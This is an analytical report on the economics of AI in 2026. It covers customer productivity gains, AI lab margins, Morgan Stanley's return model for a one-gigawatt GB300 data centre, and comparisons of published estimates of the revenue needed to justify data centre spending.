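Customers will not go on paying more for AI than they gain from it, but good evidence on their gains is scarce. A 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries found that nearly nine in ten worked at organisations that regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Benaich (2026) warns in *AI adoption in 2026* that reported use, payment and financial return are separate things. An employee of a large organisation can report a small trial as regular use, and 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp records actual payments, but these do not show whether the buyer profited.

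PwC has reported using Claude to cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but it also sells Claude projects to clients and so has reason to publicise its best one. A controlled test would compare similar teams working with and without AI, and count the time people spend checking the results.

AI spending per employee gives a rough idea of how large the gains must be. Suppose an employee costs $200,000 a year in pay and overheads, or about $16,700 a month, and produces work worth the same amount.

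| Ramp customers, October 2026 | AI spending per employee per month | Gain in output needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% by spending | $10,200 | 61% |
| Top 10% by spending | $801 | 5% |
| Median firm | $16 | 0.1% |

A 5% gain is plausible for many office jobs, and the median firm would need to save only a few minutes per employee each month to cover its AI spending. These firms could spend far more if they found useful work for AI. But their spending is growing slowly, which suggests that price is not holding them back.

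The top 1% are harder to judge, and they matter most because they provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. Some of them resell AI inside their own products, so their bills grow with sales and are a poor measure of their employees' productivity. Most are technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. If their investors became more cautious, these companies might have to cut their AI spending even where it was useful. Some executives were already complaining about their bills in June, when one told Axios that some open-weight models were "as good without the price tag" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

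New uses could reduce this dependence. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp can assign to departments in October, up from 0.8% in June. But Kharazian expects many of these teams to choose cheaper, faster models, on which labs earn less.

### What this means for labs' margins

If Anthropic's average price had been 8% lower in the third quarter, with no increase in use, its operating profit, excluding the donation charge, would have been eliminated. Its gross margin would have fallen only from about 85% to 84%, so gross margin is as poor a warning sign for a lab as it is for Nvidia.

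Optimists can point out that customers had cheaper options throughout 2026 and still spent more on the best models. When mistakes are expensive, a small advantage in reliability is worth several times the price of the tokens. Business spending on AI deployment more than quadrupled to $177 billion in 2026, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), though the firm invests in Anthropic. If use keeps growing this fast while the cost of running models falls, labs can cut prices regularly and earn more each year.

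Pessimists can reply that a lead now lasts weeks. Anthropic undercut its own Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.5, probably because OpenAI would otherwise have taken the business. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price and can fund a price war from its advertising profits. SpaceX's AI service had reached 6.3% of Ramp's customers by October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Half of AI buyers already use at least two suppliers, so any of these rivals can win business without persuading a customer to cancel a contract.

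The evidence supports high gross margins more strongly than high profits. Labs that keep releasing leading models can probably keep charging much more than it costs to run them. But they have to pay for a new model every few months to keep that premium, and competition could force them to pass on much of the saving from cheaper computing to customers. A lab's profit would improve sharply if its rivals could no longer afford to keep up, or if customers stayed when it slowed its spending on training. OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2027 will show whether customers stay with a lab whose newest model has disappointed them.

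## The return on a single data centre

Labs rent most of their compute, so a data centre owner's return depends heavily on the hourly rental price of a chip. Analysts usually estimate that return for a hypothetical site that draws one gigawatt of power. Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) implies that such a site uses about as much electricity as 850,000 average American homes.

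### Morgan Stanley's one-gigawatt model

The investment bank Morgan Stanley published a model of such a site on 27 July 2026. Its main case is a hyperscaler that rents out Nvidia GB300 chips, and 卜, in *帐算的过来！大摩：推理时代，生成式AI资本回报率或达25-50%*, gives the inputs:

1. The site holds about 410,000 chips.
2. Customers rent them for 75% of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 2.7 billion chip-hours.
3. At $8.50 an hour, that brings in $22.9 billion a year.
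4. Yearly costs are about $7.6 billion. Depreciation on servers and other computing equipment is about $5 billion, depreciation on buildings and power equipment about $1 billion, and the rest is energy and other running costs.
5. The operating profit is $15.3 billion, or 67% of revenue.

The bank puts ROIC at about 31%. Profit after tax at 21%, the US federal rate, is $12.1 billion, which implies that the bank assumed about $39 billion of capital ($12.1 billion divided by 0.31). The bank's case of a lab that runs its models on its own site also implies $39 billion, since 李 reports an after-tax profit of $17.9 billion and a ROIC of 46% for it.

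That is close to other estimates for this generation of chips. Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates $41 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment. Foxconn expects a site full of the newer Vera Rubin racks to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, and Huang put the cost at $50 billion in October.

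Morgan Stanley has a commercial interest in the build-out. It helped underwrite Anthropic's share offering, and it devised the plan for outside investors to borrow for Meta's Louisiana data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI is more than a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025). The bank's research, such as *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap* (2025), carries a notice that the bank does business with companies it covers and seeks more. The arithmetic is easy to check and holds up, but the inputs, above all the rent, deserve more suspicion.

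### Changing the inputs

Each row below changes only what it names and keeps the other inputs as they were.

| Change | ROIC in the first year |
|---|---|
| None ($8.50 an hour, 75% utilisation) | 31% |
| $10 an hour | 39% |
| $7 an hour | 23% |
| 60% utilisation | 22% |
| Computing equipment lasts half as long | 21% |
| Site costs $50 billion | 21% |
| $7 an hour, 60% utilisation and half the equipment life | 5% |

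The return is still good if only one of rents, utilisation or chip life falls short, but poor if all three do. That could easily happen, because a glut of chips would reduce rents and utilisation and make old chips obsolete sooner. Electricity matters much less. Foxconn puts the power bill for a gigawatt at $1.3 billion a year, and doubling it would take less than three percentage points off ROIC.

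To earn 10%, the owner needs a profit of $3.9 billion after tax, or $4.9 billion before tax. With costs of $7.6 billion, it therefore needs revenue of $12.5 billion, or about $4.65 per chip-hour. If the equipment lasts half as long, depreciation rises by $5 billion and the rent it needs rises to about $6.50 per chip-hour.

Purchase orders provide a check on the lower figure. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) drew on recent orders for GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. A rack costs about $5.0 million, or $5.7 million installed. With the installed cost spread over five years and $318,000 a year added for space and power, the yearly cost is $1.45 million. To cover this and earn a 10% after-tax return, the rack must bring in $4.59 per chip-hour at 75% utilisation.

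In late November 2026 the B300, the chip inside these racks, rented for more than twice that on one index. The $8.50 is therefore not too high for 2026, but the rent may not stay near it for as many years as the model assumes.

### Selling the output of models

Morgan Stanley's other two cases are labs that sell tokens through an API. In the first, the lab owns the site and uses 65% of its compute for inference. Each chip handles 2,750 tokens a second, and customers pay an average of $1.75 per million tokens. Revenue is $30.4 billion, costs are again about $7.6 billion, and ROIC is 46%. The other 35% of compute, which would mostly go on training, earns no revenue but still adds to costs, so the model includes the cost of computing for research but not the cost of researchers.

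In the second, the lab rents the same number of chips at $7.75 an hour. It takes in $40.5 billion, pays $27.9 billion in rent and keeps 25% of revenue after tax. 李 calls this 25% a ROIC, but it is a profit margin and can't be compared with the 46%. A lab that rents all its chips has very little invested capital on which to measure a return.

Morgan Stanley also appears to have assumed that the chips run 75% of the time for the lab that owns its site and 100% of the time for the lab that rents, which would favour renting in the comparison. The inputs give annual revenue of about $30.3 billion at 75% use and $40.4 billion at 100%. If the renting lab also sold only 75% of the capacity but paid for all of it, its after-tax margin would be about 6%.

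The renting lab has 31% of its revenue left before tax, and staff and research costs would probably use up all of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's costs other than compute and donations came to about a third of its revenue. Costs on that scale would leave the renting lab with a small loss.

Only about 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers. If the lab in the model that owns its site used the same share of its compute to serve customers, at the same token price, its ROIC would fall from 46% to 10%. But Anthropic earned $1.72 per dollar of compute in the third quarter, even after paying for all its research compute, while the model's renting lab earns $1.45. Anthropic's customers evidently pay more for a given amount of computing than the model assumes. SemiAnalysis goes much further, estimating that Anthropic and OpenAI could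 each earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s used only to sell tokens through an API.

A lab's profitability is very sensitive to token prices. According to 卜, the renting lab's after-tax margin ranges from −9% at $1 per million tokens to 32% at $2.50. Ownership gives more protection. Across the same prices, and with 50% to 80% of compute used for inference, ROIC ranges from 19% to 63%. Morgan Stanley notes that labs can charge more per token for larger models, but these models produce fewer tokens per chip, so revenue does not rise in proportion to price.

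Falling token prices are the most serious threat to these figures. In another report published the same day, Morgan Stanley's analysts calculate that the next two generations of Nvidia chips, Rubin and Feynman, would let data centre owners cut token prices by about 75% and keep the same profit margin, according to 费, in *怎么看待AI大回调，大摩120页研报深度解读*. The bank presents this as good news, but if prices fell that far, the GB300 site's revenue would drop from $30.4 billion to $7.6 billion, the same as its costs. The lab would then earn nothing on its $39 billion unless the site had already paid for itself.

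### The return over the site's whole life

ROIC measures the return in a single year, while the internal rate of return (IRR) covers the whole life of the investment. The IRR is the discount rate at which the present value of everything the owner will receive equals what the owner spends.

Suppose $30 billion of the $39 billion is equipment that lasts six years, $9 billion is buildings and power equipment, and the owner sells the site after six years for its remaining book value of $3 billion. In the first year the owner receives $18.1 billion in cash, made up of $12.1 billion in after-tax profit and $6 billion of depreciation.

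| Rent after the first year | ROIC in the first year | IRR | Starting rent needed for a 10% IRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $8.50 | 31% | 41% | $4.03 |
| Falls 21% a year | 31% | 23% | $6.30 |
| Falls 40% a year | 31% | 7% | $9.00 |

With steady rents, the IRR is higher than the ROIC, because the ROIC divides by the full $39 billion even though the owner recovers part of it every year. If rents fall, the IRR soon drops below the ROIC. H100 contract rents fell 21% a year up to October 2025. The 2026 five-year contracts imply a fall of 40% a year, which is probably too high.

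Delay lowers the return further. If the power connection arrives a year late, after the owner has paid for everything, and rents fall 21% a year from the date of payment, the IRR drops from 23% to 9% because the owner misses the year with the highest rents. Sites also take time to fill. In Practise's *AWS, Nebius, & AI Data Center ROIC* (2026) describes a model by a former executive at Amazon's cloud division in which utilisation starts at about 50% and rises above 90% only over six years.

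Morgan Stanley told clients that hyperscalers' reported profit margins on new business would be lower than its model's, partly because much of that business still runs on older chips and the model leaves out costs such as staff and research. It expects margins to improve as GB300s make up more of the total, and in October it kept its overall ROIC range at 25–50%, according to 张 in *AI资本开支暗藏“租赁账单”！摩根士丹利将2027年投资额上调至1.5万亿美元*.

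### Signed contracts and sceptical estimates

Long contracts are a good test of the $8.50 rent because they fix the price for years. Cape Fear Advisors used company filings to calculate yearly contract rates per megawatt of computing equipment. At Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 142 kilowatts per rack, Morgan Stanley's 410,000 chips need about 809 megawatts, so the model's rent can also be stated per megawatt and compared with the contracts.

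| Rent | $ million per megawatt a year | Site revenue, $ billion a year | ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's assumption | 28.3 | 22.9 | 31% |
| IREN, three-year contracts | more than 20 | more than 16.2 | more than 17% |
| IREN to Nvidia, five years | about 18.5 | 14.9 | 15% |
| Nscale, average contract | 13.5 | 10.9 | 7% |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | 9.7 | 7.8 | below 1% |

The comparison is rough, because the contracts were for different chips and IREN's and Nscale's costs differed from Morgan Stanley's figures. IREN's own figures for the Microsoft contract are more reliable. The data centre and its chips cost $43–45 million per megawatt, and Microsoft will pay about $48 million per megawatt over five years. IREN must pay for power, staff and interest out of the difference, so its profit depends on what the building and the used chips earn after the contract ends. IREN signed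 the contract in late 2025, near the bottom of the market.

Some 2026 customers have paid far more. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Google pays SpaceX about $11.46 per chip-hour and Anthropic about $5.27, on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. If those customers pay for every hour whether or not they use it, their prices should be compared with 75% of $8.50, or $6.38. Google's price is well above that and Anthropic's is below it, though the two may be renting different chips. HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17–18 million a year per megawatt, which would imply a ROIC of about 12% to 21%, depending on whether the megawatts refer to the whole site or only the computing equipment.

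The former AWS executive is more sceptical about present revenue. The executive's benchmark, drawn from 32 business cases, is a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, yearly revenue of $6–7 billion and a cash contribution of $3–3.5 billion. The executive says outsiders who quote yearly revenue of $25–30 billion assume peak output and list prices, while real sites have idle chips, discounts and delays between requests. One site that serves Anthropic may be running at 30–35% of capacity.

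These benchmarks do not fit together well. The executive gives a payback time of five to six years, but a $30 billion site that brings in $3–3.5 billion a year would take about nine or ten years to pay back its cost. Even if revenue climbs to the $10 billion a year that the executive expects by year six, and half of it is cash, the site will have returned only about $20 billion by then. The payback estimate probably relies on sales of other, more profitable cloud services to the same customers. The executive thinks revenue per gigawatt could eventually reach at most $20 billion. Even that would give a ROIC of 25% in Morgan Stanley's model.

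Epoch AI has modelled the costs without forecasting revenue. A site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, using the earlier GB200 chip, costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of capital. If the equipment lasts only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion. At the utilisation Morgan Stanley assumes, these costs equal roughly $2.50 and $3.90 per chip-hour, so Morgan Stanley does not seem to have understated costs, and its case depends on revenue.

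A single full site also appears to earn a higher return than a whole cloud business. Shipp and Beale (2026), in *What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?*, modelled an average of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud divisions, including equipment that has yet to earn anything, and estimated its ROIC at 16.7% in 2025. On analysts' consensus forecasts, ROIC falls to 13.9% in 2027 and recovers to 17.1% by 2030. If revenue growth slows to 10% by 2030 and the companies cut their spending only after the slowdown begins, ROIC falls to 8.7%. If growth slows to 5% and spending stays high, ROIC falls to 4.7%, which is below any reasonable cost of capital, even though revenue still grows by almost 18% a year on average.

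### Nvidia's margin and the builder's return

A builder can also earn more by paying less for its chips. The gain depends on how much of the $39 billion goes to Nvidia.

Older and broader estimates put Nvidia's share at a little over 40%. Bernstein, a research firm, estimated in 2025 that a GB200 site cost $35 billion and that Nvidia's gross profit was about 29% of that, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). At the 70% margin Bernstein assumed, Nvidia's sales would be about $14.5 billion, or 41% of the cost. Morgan Stanley estimated in October 2026 that S&P 500 companies receive about 65% of AI capex and that Nvidia gets two thirds of that, or 43% of the total. This average includes sites that use other companies' chips.

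The share is higher for a site full of GB300s. Van Nieuwerburgh's rack count and price of $4 million a rack give about $23 billion per gigawatt. Data Gravity's purchase orders, at $5 million a rack, give $28 billion for 410,000 chips, though large buyers pay less. Data Gravity says Nvidia's products make up more than 92% of the value of a rack, so Nvidia would receive between about $21 billion and $26 billion. This fits Kress's figure of $25 billion for the generation before Vera Rubin.

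The table assumes that Nvidia receives $23 billion, that its products cost it $5.75 billion to make and that they last six years.

| Nvidia's gross margin | Nvidia's price, $ billion | Nvidia's gross profit, $ billion | Cost of the site, $ billion | Builder's ROIC at $8.50 | Rent needed for a 10% ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 28.8 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 25% | $5.28 |
| 75% | 23.0 | 17.3 | 39.0 | 31% | $4.65 |
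| 60% | 14.4 | 8.6 | 30.4 | 44% | $3.72 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 5.8 | 27.5 | 49% | $3.40 |

Cutting Nvidia's gross margin from 75% to 50% halves its prices and reduces its gross profit by two thirds. The builder's ROIC rises from 31% to 49%, or to 46% if Nvidia receives only $20 billion. Custom chips already offer some of this saving. Bernstein estimated that racks of custom chips, whose suppliers earn margins of about 50%, would reduce the cost of a whole site by 19%. That would raise ROIC to about 41% if the chips earned as much rent as Nvidia's.

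Whether Nvidia could charge more depends on how fast rents fall. If they fall 21% a year from $8.50, Nvidia could raise its price from $23 billion to about $38 billion before the builder's IRR dropped to 10%, so the current price leaves the builder a large profit. If rents fall 40% a year, the builder is already paying too much at $23 billion.

In July 2026 Nvidia began offering credit support to smaller cloud companies in return for part of their revenue from the supported capacity, on top of the normal price of the equipment, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA DSX Promises More Revenue per Gigawatt. Who Actually Captures It?*. Nvidia's income would therefore rise and fall with rents. If Nvidia took a hypothetical 10% of the revenue of Morgan Stanley's site, the owner's ROIC would fall from 31% to 26%.

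Builders may not keep the benefit of cheaper chips for long. If Nvidia's margin were 50% for every buyer and chips were plentiful, competition would push rents towards $3.40. An owner that had paid the old price would then earn a ROIC of about 3%. A cut in Nvidia's margin therefore helps the next builders and hurts the hyperscalers and neoclouds that bought in 2026.

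## The revenue the whole build-out needs

Morgan Stanley's one-gigawatt site earns 31% a year by renting out its chips at $8.50 an hour. A single owner can treat that rent as given, but all the owners together can earn it only if people and businesses spend enough on AI to cover the rent on all their chips.

### The calculation

A data centre owner who has to repay investors is like a household with a mortgage. Equal yearly payments must return the original sum and also pay a return on whatever is still outstanding. The formula is:

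yearly cash needed = capital × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the asset's life in years. At a 10% return, $100 of equipment that lasts six years must bring in $22.96 in cash a year, and $100 of buildings that last twenty years must bring in $11.75. The revenue needed is this cash divided by the cash margin, the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs.

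Morgan Stanley puts the four largest hyperscalers' data centre spending at $917 billion in 2026. Suppose two thirds of it buys equipment that lasts six years and one third buys buildings and power equipment that last twenty. This is close to the 66/34 split in Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* and to Van Nieuwerburgh's costs for a single site. With a 10% return before tax (roughly 8% after it) and a 60% cash margin:

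1. The equipment needs $611 billion × 0.2296, or $140 billion a year.
2. The buildings need $306 billion × 0.1175, or $36 billion a year.
3. The revenue needed is $176 billion ÷ 0.60, or about $294 billion a year.

Each row below changes one assumption.

| Change | Revenue needed, $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| None | 294 |
| Cash margin of 93% | 190 |
| Cash margin of 50% | 353 |
| Required return of 15% | 351 |
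| Cash from equipment falls 21% a year | 426 in the first year |
| Equipment lasts three years | 470 |

The 93% margin comes from Morgan Stanley's model of a single site, which leaves out staff and research. The former Amazon executive's benchmark, which includes idle chips and discounts, implies a margin of about 50%. The life of the equipment matters more than either margin. In the row with falling cash, cash falls at the rate H100 contract rents did up to October 2025, so owners must earn much more at the start to make up for the later years.

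Morgan Stanley's spending figures for 2025 to 2027 are $466 billion, $917 billion and $1.47 trillion, a total of $2.85 trillion. On the same assumptions, that spending requires revenue of about $914 billion a year by 2028, or $1.46 trillion if equipment lasts three years.

Data centre owners must receive these sums, and users have to pay more, because labs also have staff and other costs. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If every lab did the same, and data centre owners had no other customers, users would have to spend about $507 billion a year to support the 2026 investment, and $1.6 trillion to support all three years.

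### The published estimates

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, was one of the first to attempt this calculation. In September 2023 Nvidia was selling AI chips at a rate of about $50 billion a year. Cahn (2023), in *AI's $200B Question*, doubled this to cover energy costs, then doubled it again so that the company using the chips could earn a 50% margin. One year's chips therefore had to generate $200 billion in revenue over their lifetimes. He made generous guesses at the AI revenue of OpenAI and ten large technology companies and still found a gap of more than $125 billion.

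Cahn (2024), in *AI's $600B Question*, applied the same formula to Nvidia sales of about $150 billion a year and got a required revenue of $600 billion, with a gap of $500 billion. He also answered critics who compared data centres to railways. He argued that anyone can build a cluster of AI chips, so competition pushes rents down towards running costs, whereas the owner of the only track between two cities can charge a high price. He added that better chips make old ones less valuable, which does not happen to railway track. Rents fell for more than a year after he wrote this, but then rose sharply in 2026.

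According to the consulting firm Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), the world may need 200 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, at a cost of about $500 billion a year. Bain calculated the revenue needed from the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably spend on capex, which it judged to be about a quarter, rather than from a required return. At that ratio, $500 billion of capex needs $2 trillion of revenue. Even if companies moved all their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI, revenue would fall $800 billion short.

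JPMorgan's November 2025 estimate is the lowest relative to the spending it covers. The bank calculated that a 10% return required $650 billion of revenue a year, the equivalent of $35 a month from every iPhone user. The calculation covers investment through 2030, with the revenue continuing "in perpetuity", according to 3DTested's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. *AI Infrastructure Demands $650 Billion in Annual Revenue for Viable Returns* puts that investment at more than $5 trillion. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized?* describes the 10% as the return on "current AI investments", which could be misread as a more modest amount of capital.

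A 10% return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, so $650 billion of annual revenue is enough only if 77% of it remains as cash after operating costs and the assets never wear out. If two thirds of the $5 trillion buys equipment that lasts six years, replacing it costs about $556 billion a year at today's prices. That would leave $94 billion for electricity, staff and a return. JPMorgan may have treated replacement differently, but on these assumptions its $650 billion would not provide a 10% return.

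Bob Elliott, who writes an investment newsletter, found in June that AI revenue had finally overtaken depreciation, which he called "a very low bar" (*The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex*, 2026). In the worked example, depreciation on the 2026 spending would be about $117 billion a year, and the owners would need two and a half times that in revenue. Elliott concluded that even a decent return on the planned capex would require revenue growth to accelerate over the next five years from its recent 100% a year. Growth of exactly 100% a year would turn $100 billion of revenue into $3.2 trillion in that time.

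In July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised Cahn's estimate of the revenue needed to cover one year's capex to $1.5 trillion. He reached this figure in two ways, from Nvidia's projected sales and by doubling the hyperscalers' expected data centre spending of about $750 billion. Adding his earlier estimates gives about $3 trillion of lifetime revenue needed for everything built since ChatGPT's launch. Cahn warned that the method based on Nvidia's sales would increasingly underestimate the revenue needed, because it leaves out custom chips and the rising cost of memory. Nvidia's data centre sales in the October quarter would already raise the $1.5 trillion estimate to about $1.7 trillion.

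In Shipp and Beale's model of the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud divisions, a 17.1% ROIC in 2030 requires combined revenue to grow about 34% a year, from about $278 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion. In the case where ROIC falls to 8.7%, revenue grows 22% a year and reaches about $750 billion.

Bain updated its estimate in September. The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) reports that yearly spending could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031 and would then need revenue of $6 trillion, the same four-to-one ratio as before. Uses that Bain can identify today would bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion, according to *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In* (McGeever, 2026). The remaining $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from new products, robotics and autonomous systems. Productivity gains at ordinary businesses would not be enough, as *AI spending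 is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out.

*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) describes an estimate that the research firm Gartner published in October. Gartner expects capex of $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030 and calculates that owners need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of 2030 to earn a 12% return. It forecasts at most $3.6 trillion. On its forecasts, owners will not earn 12% before the end of 2032, and more than $3.5 trillion of assets could face write-downs by 2030.

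A Columbia Business School model, also reported in October, covers only the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026), the model's central case is nearly $9 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, 188 gigawatts of new capacity and $3.55 trillion of revenue needed each year once the sites mature. That is about $19 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, 50% more than Morgan Stanley's site needs to earn a 10% ROIC.

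### Why the estimates differ

Cahn's figures are for the equipment's whole life, Gartner's are totals up to 2030, and the others are yearly. The estimates also cover very different amounts of spending. Recalculating them all with the worked example's assumptions removes much of the disagreement.

| Estimate | Spending covered | Published revenue need | Owners' revenue need on common assumptions |
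|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, July 2026 | $750 billion, one year | $1.5 trillion over its life | $240 billion a year |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion a year | $1.0 trillion a year |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | $5 trillion through 2030 | $650 billion a year | $1.6 trillion a year |
| Bain, September 2026 | $1.5 trillion every year | $6 trillion a year | $2.9 trillion a year |
| Columbia, October 2026 | $9 trillion through 2032 | $3.55 trillion a year | $2.9 trillion a year |
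| Gartner, October 2026 | $7.5 trillion, 2025–2030 | $8.5 trillion by 2030 | $4.6–7.0 trillion by 2030 |

Six years of revenue at $240 billion a year comes to $1.44 trillion, almost exactly the figure Cahn's simple method gives. But his 50% margin has to cover both the cloud company and the company selling the AI product. If users pay labs that spend 58 cents of each dollar on compute, users must spend about $2.5 trillion over the six years.

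Bain's estimates are high partly because its ratio describes a mature company that is still paying for many years of past investment. The common-assumption figures for Bain cover six years of steady spending. If spending stayed at $1.5 trillion for twenty years, the owners would also be paying for twenty years of buildings, and the revenue needed would rise from $2.9 trillion to about $4.3 trillion. Bain's ratio is therefore a reasonable guide for a permanent building programme, but it overstates the revenue needed for one that has just started or will soon slow down.

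The range for Gartner is based on capex rising steadily from $1.2 trillion in 2027 to $1.8 trillion in 2030. Owners need $4.6 trillion in revenue by 2030 if equipment starts earning the year after they buy it, and $7.0 trillion if it earns for the whole year they buy it in. Both figures are below Gartner's $8.5 trillion estimate but above the $3.6 trillion it forecasts, so there is still a gap, but a smaller one than Gartner's.

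Gartner's forecast also assumes that no more than 30% of users' spending reaches data centre owners. At 30%, $3.6 trillion for owners implies about $12 trillion of AI revenue over the six years, which is plausible only if the $4.4 trillion of AI revenue that Hong quotes is for 2030 alone. If owners received 58% of the $12 trillion, as they do of Anthropic's revenue, they would get about $7 trillion, and most of the gap would close. Companies that add AI to ordinary software probably spend much less than Anthropic on compute, so the average share should be between 30% and 58%. Nobody has measured this share well, though it matters as much as the forecast of total revenue.

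### What users pay in late 2026

Many published totals for AI revenue count the same money several times. Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $9.9 billion of that on compute, and its suppliers recorded that amount as revenue too. Adding the two gives nearly $27 billion, though users spent only $17.0 billion. When a cloud company uses some of the money to buy Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records that portion a third time.

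S&P Global (2026) expects "AI-exposed revenue" at 58 companies to reach $1.354 trillion in 2026, up from $468 billion at the end of 2023. Gartner (2026) forecast in May that worldwide AI spending would total $2.59 trillion in 2026, more than 45% of it on infrastructure. These totals help measure the industry's size, but they include much of the spending that users have to repay.

*Dario Perkins on the AI capex debate* (Perkins, 2026), a note from the research firm TS Lombard, argued that the surge in revenue was still largely money circulating within the industry, and that AI spending could last only if far more revenue came from consumers and businesses outside it.

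The total is much smaller if it counts only what final customers pay. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October and OpenAI's was near $50 billion, so the two largest labs were together receiving about $130 billion a year. Menlo Ventures, counting more broadly, put business spending on AI in 2026 at $177 billion. If ChatGPT's 100 million paying users spend an average of $20 a month, they add $24 billion, which brings the total to about $200 billion.

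That $200 billion could be too high if Menlo counted both a coding tool's sales and its payments to an AI lab, or too low because spending grew through the year and the December rate was probably above the year's average. Sceptics have published lower figures. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So* (anomalyinvestments, 2026) put AI revenue at $50–150 billion a year in mid-2026, even after crediting AI with all recent growth in cloud sales. Anthropic's rapid growth since then has made the lower end of that range untenable.

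If 58% of the $200 billion reaches data centre owners, they receive about $116 billion a year from users. That is roughly three quarters of the $149 billion needed to support the four hyperscalers' 2025 spending, and it leaves nothing for the $294 billion a year their 2026 spending will need. Much of the 2026 equipment was not yet running, so the shortfall does not prove the investment has failed. Some of the spending replaces ordinary cloud servers, which have their own paying customers. However, neoclouds, Oracle and SpaceX receive part of the $116 billion and have their own investments to repay.

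A narrower measure gives a bigger shortfall. Gartner (2026) forecast in August that customers would spend $42 billion in 2026 and $66 billion in 2027 on rented cloud capacity designed for AI. Anthropic spent $18.9 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, so either Gartner's definition excludes many large contracts or one lab accounts for a large part of the market.

### Gains inside search and advertising

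Some of the return on AI never appears as AI revenue. Meta's return comes mostly through advertising, so a test that counts only AI subscriptions and token sales would show its data centres earning almost nothing.

The formula shows how large these gains have to be. Meta expects to spend about $140 billion on capex in 2026. At the worked example's mix and return, it needs about $27 billion of extra cash a year to justify that spending, a fifth of its operating cash flow over the latest twelve months. It needs less extra revenue than a company that rents out chips, because extra advertising costs little to deliver. At a 90% cash margin, Meta would need $30 billion of extra advertising revenue, while a chip rental company with a 60% margin would need $45 billion of extra rent.

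Meta's operating cash flow in the year to September 2026 was $17 billion higher than in calendar 2025. AI could plausibly have produced a large part of that increase, but so could more users, higher advertising prices or a strong economy. Meta can measure an AI feature's effect by switching it off for some users and comparing the results, but outsiders can see only total cash flow.

Some of Alphabet's AI spending may only protect search revenue it already had. Such spending can be worthwhile for shareholders, but it does not bring in new money to pay for the data centres. It would therefore be equally misleading to count all or none of Google's search revenue as a return on AI.

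### Can revenue grow fast enough?

To support the spending of 2025 to 2027, users would have to pay about $1.6 trillion a year by late 2028, eight times as much as in late 2026. Their payments would have to grow about 9% a month for two years. If owners sold everything directly to users, with no lab's costs to cover, $914 billion a year would be enough, which would require growth of 6.5% a month.

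Revenue grew fast enough in 2026. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $30 billion in April, according to CoBank, an American agricultural lender, and it reached $81 billion in October. The combined run-rate of Anthropic and OpenAI rose about 8% in October, with all of the growth coming from Anthropic. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, argued that AI revenue of $400 billion a year by the end of the decade was plausible, when the two labs were on track to earn $20 billion in 2025. About a year later, the labs had reached a third of that $400 billion.

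Owners also report that they could sell more if they had more capacity. Google Cloud's revenue rose 82% in the second quarter of 2026, and Alphabet's finance chief said demand still exceeded the company's investment, according to CFO Dive. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan raised its forecast for the build-out to $5.5 trillion in June and argued that the investment was becoming more profitable. Even Cahn now sees a clearer way to pay for the data centres, thanks to AI coding tools.

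Optimists make the larger claim that businesses will pay for AI from wages as well as software budgets. According to 李, Morgan Stanley values the market for knowledge work at $20–30 trillion a year and expects businesses to spend about $812 billion on AI by 2027, a forecast based on how quickly companies adopted cloud computing. By the second quarter of 2026, a quarter of S&P 500 companies could quantify their gains from generative AI, up from 14% a year earlier.

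On that measure, $1.6 trillion is 5–8% of the cost of knowledge work. The top tenth of Ramp's customers already spend about 5% of an employee's assumed cost on AI, but the median customer spends 0.1%. The average employer would therefore have to spend at least as large a share as the top tenth do now. Customers also want to keep some of the benefit. If they pass half of their gains to AI suppliers, they need gains equal to 11–16% of their knowledge-work costs.

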